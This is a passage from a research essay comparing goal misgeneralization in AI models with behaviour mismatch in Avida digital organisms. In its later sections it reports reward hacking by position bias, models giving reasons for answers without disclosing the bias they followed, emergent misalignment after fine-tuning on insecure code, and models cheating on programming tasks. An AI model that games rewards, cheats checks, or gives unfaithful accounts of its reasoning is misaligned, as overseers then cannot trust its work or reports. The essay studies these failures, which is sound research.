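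In the populations that switched every 30 generations, the lineage that eventually survived typically became suited to its new environment within three updates of a switch, less than a third of a generation. But this measurement covers only the survivors. An ordinary organism alive at the switch would keep performing the old functions and be penalized. If an experimenter copied it and turned off mutation, it would fail the frozen-organism test described earlier, however quickly its relatives' descendants could have recovered. Kumawat and colleagues also let mutation rates evolve and found that higher rates helped populations adapt to entirely new environments, while nearby mutants suited to the opposite environment helped with ones they had met before, in both cases by producing better descendants.

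A rough calculation shows why slow alternation might favour re-evolution. Suppose that checking the environment costs an organism a fraction c of its growth in each generation, and that the environment switches every T generations. A rigid lineage pays nothing for checking, but after each switch it loses a fraction s of its growth for L generations while mutants take over. Between one switch and the next, the total losses are roughly

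sensing: c × T

re-evolving: s × L.

With the illustrative values c = 0.05, s = 0.7 and L = 2, a population that re-evolves loses 1.4 per period. One that senses the environment loses 0.75 if the environment switches every 15 generations and 2.0 if it switches every 40, so sensing is better only when switching is fast. This fits Lalejini and Ofria's finding that plasticity drops with longer periods, which they explain similarly. However, the calculation ignores how easily either solution evolves.

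Ordinary training on mixed levels has no equivalent of this choice, because each batch of experience can contain both kinds of level and one network has to handle them with the same weights. Re-evolution corresponds to training a network again after each change. In the University of Vermont's *One and done not enough PNAS study challenges traditional biological research*, computer scientist Nick Cheney compares evolution in changing environments to online continual learning, in which AI systems keep learning as new tasks arrive. The comparison fits systems that never stop learning, but goal misgeneralization concerns what a network does before anyone corrects it.

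### What happens to other useful traits

The 2021 experiment also tested how alternating between two environments affects traits that are beneficial in both. It compared populations that could sense the changes, populations whose sensing instructions the experimenters had disabled, and populations in a constant environment. The alternating environment switched every 100 updates, or about 15 to 20 generations. After a first phase of 200,000 updates, the experimenters founded new populations, each from the most common genome in an old one. They discarded any population in the sensing group whose most common genome was not optimally plastic, so the results are about the effects of plasticity and cannot show how often it evolves.

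In one version of the second phase, which lasted as long as the first, organisms could gain 10% in speed for each of 71 additional functions, whatever the environment. Lineages that could not sense the environment discovered more of these functions than the others, but they also lost far more and ended up performing fewer. They lost functions 11,229 times, compared with 142 times for the plastic lineages and 631 for those in the constant environment. In 97% of the losses without sensing, one of the six alternating functions changed at the same time. Apparently, mutations that removed a function that had just become harmful often removed a useful one too.

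Another version added an instruction that only slowed the organism, by 10% each time it ran. At the end, the most common genome ran it in 14% of the populations without sensing and in none of the others. Changing conditions can therefore damage unrelated traits when organisms cannot respond to the change during their lives. This would count as a loss of capability, because the organisms stopped doing useful things.

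*Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* describes an experiment closer to the example of an organism that keeps computing EQU after the bonus for it has gone. Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria started 150 populations from an ancestor that already performed EQU and a second operation, XOR. Performing XOR always multiplied an organism's speed by 8. In 50 populations, performing EQU always multiplied it by 32. In another 50, the EQU bonus came and went in a regular cycle, and in the other 50, a penalty of the same size replaced the bonus during the off periods.

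When the penalty applied, EQU almost vanished from the population, but it returned quickly once the bonus did. When the bonus disappeared without a penalty, fewer organisms performed EQU, and the drop grew larger over the experiment. Mismatch thus became shorter-lived, but through changes in which organisms were alive. The genomes also changed so that one mutation could more easily switch EQU off and another could switch it back on. They kept remnants of instructions that had once helped compute EQU, which may have made recovery easier.

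After 200,000 updates, the experimenters added small bonuses for 75 new tasks to test whether a history of change helps populations with unfamiliar tasks. Populations in the mild cycle, which had no penalties, discovered more of these tasks than those in the harsh cycle. The paper concludes that mild alternation makes populations better at adapting to new conditions. However, populations in the mild cycle did not perform significantly more tasks at the end than those in the constant environment, and those still in the harsh cycle performed far fewer than either. When the harsh cycle stopped, discovery of new tasks recovered to about the level of the constant environment. The evidence for a general benefit from change is therefore weak. Even a clear benefit would have been faster evolution, which does not show how an unchanged organism acts in a new environment.

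### The choice of environments

Each of these Avida experiments used a small set of logic operations. In *The variability of evolvability*, Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025) tested 105 pairs of environments to see how far such results depend on the environments chosen. Their organisms were networks of genes that controlled a row of cells. Each cell repeatedly updated its state based on its own state and its neighbours', which produced a two-dimensional pattern. Fitness measured how closely this pattern matched a target, and every so often the target switched to the other one in the pair.

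Alternation had no consistent effect on the highest fitness that populations reached, though average fitness tended to rise. With some pairs of targets, alternating populations did better than populations that had evolved with either target alone, and with others they did worse than both. Some pairs led to single organisms that could produce both patterns, and others led to organisms that a few mutations could convert from one pattern to the other.

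Petak and colleagues looked for features that would predict when alternation helped. The overlap between the two patterns did not predict this, and their difficulty did not predict the highest fitness reached. In a detailed study of 15 pairs, the only useful predictor they found was how much random mutations to the best organism changed its fitness in the next environment. It explained about half the variation after they excluded two outliers. In one case where alternation helped, many mutations raised fitness under the next target. In one where it hurt, evolution under the first target had left the population in a state where almost no mutations affected fitness under the next, so selection had almost no fitness differences to act on.

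In the main version of the experiment, each target came with its own starting state for the row of cells, which an organism could in principle use as a cue to produce the right pattern. In another version, the starting state stayed the same when the target changed, so organisms had no information about which target applied, and no single organism could match both. Average fitness still rose, but the highest fitness generally fell slightly. A rise in average fitness under alternating targets is therefore poor evidence that organisms have learned to respond to their situation.

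### Where the prediction holds

Training or evolving in situations where two rules call for different actions can produce a network or digital organism that acts correctly in either kind of situation. This happened with the agents that learned to fetch cheese anywhere and with the optimally plastic Avida organisms, both of which needed usable information about their situation. These results support the weak version of the shared-cause view, which holds that a lack of such situations allows both failures.

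The evidence does not show that the same amount of variation prevents both failures. Researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels for networks and found thresholds, but the Avida experiments on alternation all divided time equally between the two states. Those experiments varied how fast the environment switched, which the maze experiments did not. The Avida experimenters also did not choose environments based on how badly the organisms were doing, as a regret-based adversary would.

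The agents faced newly generated mazes, whereas Lalejini and Ofria tested organisms in the two environments their ancestors had lived in for thousands of generations. Success there shows that an organism avoids the mismatch its ancestors were selected to avoid, but it is unknown whether the organism would handle an unfamiliar environment. The experiments also recorded which logic functions an organism performed without separating its skill from its goal. The evidence from digital organisms therefore supports the prediction that a varied environment prevents mismatch, but these experiments did not test whether it prevents skilled pursuit of a wrong goal.

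A closer test would use the fixed rule proposed earlier, which rewards EQU only when a signal is on, but would also penalize EQU when the signal is off and mix both situations within each generation. The signal could be off for 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% or 50% of newborns, chosen at random across the grid. Mixing would prevent long periods in which rigid organisms suit the conditions everywhere on the grid. The experimenter would then freeze the organisms and test them with the signal off.

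Under the two-rule model, if checking the signal reduces an organism's growth by 2% and avoiding the penalty prevents a 50% loss, checking should spread in this experiment only when the signal is off for more than 2 ÷ 50, or 4%, of organisms. Reducing the growth lost to checking should lower that threshold. Penalizing a network for extra computation, as proposed earlier, would show whether its threshold on the same task moves in the same way. If it did not, varied training might still help prevent both failures, but the amount of variation needed might depend on different factors in each.

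## What pretraining changes

The CoinRun agent and most digital organisms started with almost no information about their environments. By contrast, developers first pretrain current language models to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. They then fine-tune the models on examples of the desired behaviour, and often use reinforcement learning as well. Because of pretraining, a model already represents a great deal about what people want before anyone rewards it for a task. Lessons from systems without such knowledge may not apply to it.

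### How the starting point can decide the goal

Optimists argue that pretraining makes the intended goal easier to learn. An untrained CoinRun agent has to learn from pixels that coins matter, and moving right is simpler to learn. A language model already has a concept of helpfulness from pretraining, so it doesn't need a crude proxy for it. Further training only has to connect that concept to the model's behavior, which may take a smaller change than learning a proxy from scratch.

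But pretraining also makes many goals other than the intended one easy to find. Pretraining text describes flatterers, swindlers, employees who behave only while the boss is watching, and fictional robots that turn on their makers. An honest adviser and a skilled flatterer may give the same answers in every situation that training covers, so a model that fully understands the difference between them may still end up acting as the flatterer.

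In the two-rule model of selection and learning, this is a disagreement about the value of p, the probability of following the goal, when training begins. If no situation in training distinguishes the two rules, p stays at the value set by pretraining.

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove something similar for a simple classifier that adds up weighted signals. If some setting of the weights fits the training examples best, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate ends at

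final weights = part fixed by the examples + part of the starting weights that the examples cannot test.

Suppose a classifier chooses between right and left using two signals, the directions of the coin and of the level's far end. Each signal is +1 for right and −1 for left, and in training they always agree. If 1.8% of the training labels are wrong, the weights on the two signals fit best when they sum to 4. Gradient descent changes both weights equally, so training preserves any initial difference between them.

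| Starting weights (coin, far end) | Final weights | Chance of following the coin when the signals disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 50% |
| 2, 0 | 3, 1 | 88% |
| 0, 2 | 1, 3 | 12% |

All three classifiers end up with the same predictions on the training examples. Optimists hope pretraining puts more weight on the coin, and their critics fear it may put more on the far end. In a real network, fine-tuning can also change the features themselves, so the starting point doesn't determine the outcome this exactly.

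A system can also have evidence of its mistake and not act on it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an example, though the agent was not a pretrained language model. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. In training, it could follow an expert bot that visited them correctly. When the experimenters substituted a bot that visited them in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, and did worse than it would have by moving at random. It was penalized repeatedly and could observe its own rewards throughout, but it kept following the bot.

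More knowledge could make goal misgeneralization worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of how the world works and a model of what is rewarding. Improving the world model should reduce capability failures, but if the model of what is rewarding is biased, the agent will then plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

### Proxies in pretrained image classifiers

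Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested whether pretraining helps image classifiers cope with changed conditions. Classifiers that are more accurate on familiar images tend to be more accurate on changed ones too, so the team checked whether a pretrained model did better on changed images than expected for a model trained from scratch with the same accuracy on familiar images.

Pretraining often helped substantially when the new images had a feature absent from the training images, such as an unfamiliar tint. It helped very little when every new image could have appeared in training and only the proportions had changed. For example, if 90% of the cats in training are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, a classifier may use the setting to tell them apart. In one test of this kind, the experimenters added a tint that correlated with the correct label in training but not afterwards. Pretrained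 models had almost no advantage over models trained from scratch, whether the correlation was strong or weak.

The experiments leave open whether pretraining would have prevented the original CoinRun agent's failure. None of that agent's training levels had a displaced coin, so the test showed it something new, and pretraining can affect how a network responds to new things. If 2% of the training levels have displaced coins, the test changes only the proportions, and the results suggest that pretraining would add little.

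Pretraining reduced how many well-chosen examples a classifier needed. In a large collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women were blond but only 2% of the men, so gender was a proxy for hair colour. A pretrained model trained on the whole collection did little better than models trained from scratch. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then made a small set in which each photograph had an edited copy with the other hair colour, so only the hair could predict the answer. With just 64 of these images, all of women, the pretrained model became accurate and relied much less on gender. Models trained from scratch needed many more images to reach similar accuracy.

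This somewhat supports the optimists, because a developer who knows the proxy may be able to remove it with a small set of examples. But every pair in the small set separated hair colour from the proxy, so the result doesn't show that a pretrained model would need a smaller share of distinguishing situations in a large mixed set. These classifiers also only label images, so they can rely on a proxy without pursuing anything.

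### Goals in pretrained language models

Shah and colleagues give an early example from a language model. They showed Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, 10 sample dialogues about arithmetic expressions. Each expression had two unknown variables, and in each dialogue the computer asked the user for their values and then gave the answer. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The prompt included an explicit instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. But the 10 samples were consistent both with asking only about unknowns and with always asking at least one question.

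Nobody rewarded Gopher for this task or changed its weights, so the example only loosely fits the definition of goal misgeneralization used so far. Shah and colleagues use a broader definition that does not require reinforcement learning. They call a model capable of a task if prompting or a little more training can get it to do the task well in much less time than training a model from scratch would take. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the model was capable of the intended task but its behaviour fits some other goal. A pretrained model is capable of many tasks in this sense, so more of its failures will count as goal misgeneralization. Gopher is also an old model, so the example is better evidence that such failures can occur than of how current models behave.

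Shah and colleagues also list InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, which sometimes gave informative answers to harmful requests. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* calls it speculative to attribute this to goal misgeneralization rather than a flawed reward. To tell which it was, we would need to know whether the people and models that scored its answers had ever favoured harmful ones.

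*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports the closest recent parallel to CoinRun. A language model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was option A learned to choose answers by position. Its behaviour also shifted on data it had not trained on. The training labels were correct, so the reward was not flawed. Presumably the model already understood what it means to answer a question correctly, and it learned the proxy anyway. The paper also describes a 2023 experiment that produced a similar bias without further training. When the sample questions in a prompt always had A as the answer, models gave reasons for choosing A without mentioning the pattern, and accuracy fell by up to 36%.

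The paper calls its result goal misgeneralization, and it probably is under the definition by Shah and colleagues. Langosco and colleagues' test, which separates pursuing a goal from following a fixed routine, is harder to pass because "answer A" is about as simple as a routine can be. The case for a goal would be stronger if the model still worked out the correct option and then chose A anyway.

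The shift on unfamiliar data resembles emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on many others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, this wider misbehavior did not appear. This supports the reply to the optimists. What the models learned apparently depended on what sort of character would write such code in that situation, and they had learned about such characters in pretraining.

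MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a similar spread in models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. The reward there was flawed because it reinforced cheating, and the training examples in the experiment by Betley and colleagues were themselves examples of bad behaviour. Neither case is goal misgeneralization as defined here, which requires a correct training signal. Both are still relevant because the training signal covered a narrow range of situations and the model's behaviour changed far outside it.

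### Maze agents trained in two stages

Pretraining a large language model hundreds of times, with a different history each time, would be extremely expensive. Brown and Young could do something similar with the small maze agents they trained to fetch coloured shapes.

Each agent started with random weights and trained in newly generated mazes of 8 by 8 squares. It earned 1 for reaching its goal object and lost 0.1 for every other move. The first stage lasted 3 million steps. Many agents then went through a second stage of the same length, usually with a different goal object, and some mazes contained a distractor that was worth nothing. This produced 298 agents. Brown and Young then stopped training and put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. They ran 100 trials with each pair.

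Training had mostly left these choices open, so the agents might have chosen erratically. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent picks one object over the other. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs predicted the agent's usual choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even among objects they had never been trained to fetch.

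Brown and Young studied the effects of training history in the 108 agents that had trained without distractors. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and it learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than one trained only on the red cross.

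They explain these effects with a model in which training raises the value of the goal's features until their total reaches a fixed level. A simplified version, in which the level is 1 and all features start at 0 and gain value equally fast, gives these values:

| Training history | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
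| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

After training on the red diamond, red is already worth 0.5, so the red cross needs only another 0.5, which is split between red and cross. If the two goals had no feature in common, the second would start at 0 whatever the first was, and the order would make no difference. In the experiment, too, order had a strong effect only when the goals shared a feature.

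The full model lets some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another. Its average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. The error was almost as low, at 0.153, for a version that left out the order of the stages, but much higher, at 0.204, for one that used only the last stage. What an agent had been trained on therefore mattered much more than the order.

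The result suggests that later training of language models may leave earlier preferences in place when it doesn't test them. But the agents were first trained on nearly the same task, which is very different from broad pretraining on text. Brown and Young used one network design and trained each agent only once. Many of their tests also had no right answer, so those tests show what the agents preferred but not that they misgeneralized.

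### Digital organisms with a short or long history

The closest experiment with digital organisms varied the length of a population's evolutionary history. In *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms*, Bundy, Ofria and Lenski (2021) evolved 10 Avida populations from an ancestor that could copy itself but perform no logic functions. The environment rewarded 38 functions. They took the most common genome from each population after 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 updates (500,000 updates is about 66,000 generations).

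Each of these 30 genomes then founded 10 populations in each of two new environments, making 600 populations in all. One environment rewarded the 38 old functions and 38 new ones. The other rewarded only the new ones. After another 100,000 updates, Bundy and colleagues divided the results for fitness into three parts:

- **Adaptation:** the average change from the founders to their descendants.
- **Chance:** the differences among populations with the same founder.
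- **History:** the differences among groups of populations with different founders.

In the environment that still rewarded the old functions, adaptation contributed several times as much as history when the founders had the shortest history, but no more than history when they had the longest. In the environment that rewarded only new functions, adaptation contributed more than history within a few thousand updates, even when the founders had the longest history, and the length of that history hardly affected how much the populations adapted.

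Bundy and colleagues conclude that a long history constrained adaptation only when the old and new environments were similar. The older lineages started with higher fitness, which also varied more among them, and they kept this advantage where the new environment still rewarded the old functions. They may have had less left to gain, so the result doesn't mean they had become worse at evolving.

Both experiments found lasting effects of earlier history, but Brown and Young recorded what agents did once they could no longer change, while Bundy and colleagues recorded how fit Avida populations were after evolving further. Shah and colleagues' definition of capability depends on how quickly further training succeeds. Under that definition, the Avida measurement is closer to a test of a lineage's capabilities than of its goals.

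One moment in the Avida experiment resembles a test of unchanged organisms. When the founders entered the environment that rewarded only new functions, their fitness collapsed, mainly because they could not perform most of those functions. This was a clear mismatch, but it showed a lack of capability rather than skilled pursuit of a wrong goal.

A network that keeps learning makes a fairer comparison with an evolving population. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees in a world where trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first the agent was so unskilled that chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. Its early experience had favoured a habit that became harmful because the agent got better at chopping, and further learning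 eventually corrected the habit, as further selection might in a population.

### Whether old goals persist in the same way

Someone could compare the persistence of old behaviour directly by counting how many of the 38 old functions the organisms still perform after evolving in the environment that rewards only new ones. Bundy and colleagues left the loss of old functions to future work, but they describe an earlier Avida experiment by Ostrowski and colleagues, in which organisms that performed many functions moved to an environment that rewarded only one. Most of the mutations that removed an old function brought no benefit in the new environment, so much of the loss was due to chance. But mutations that removed an old function and were also beneficial were more common than expected in the ancestry of the final organisms, so selection also contributed.

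Old behaviour may therefore last longer under gradient descent than in Avida. In the simple classifier and in the model of the maze agents, gradient descent doesn't change what the current training cannot test, so an old preference can last indefinitely. In Avida, mutations keep arising whether or not a function is rewarded, and an organism may waste energy performing a useless function, so we should expect unrewarded functions to decay unless they share instructions with something useful. The evolution strategies used on language models are an intermediate case, since random noise can change weights that the task does not test.

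Brown and Young kept both stages at 3 million steps, so their data don't show whether a longer first stage makes the preferences learned in it harder to remove. A matched experiment could vary the length of the first stage for both maze agents and digital organisms, then test frozen copies at several points in the second. If a longer first stage had the same effect in both systems, digital organisms might help estimate how much later training it takes to overcome an earlier preference.

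Digital organisms would still be no guide to which goals a pretrained model will adopt. Bundy's organisms had no concept of honesty and no character to imitate, both of which fine-tuning might bring out in a language model. Even Brown and Young's model, which was fitted to agents trained on colours and shapes, predicts preferences only among those features. To judge whether a language model will act as an honest adviser or a flatterer, researchers have to study its own training data and test it in situations where the two would answer differently.
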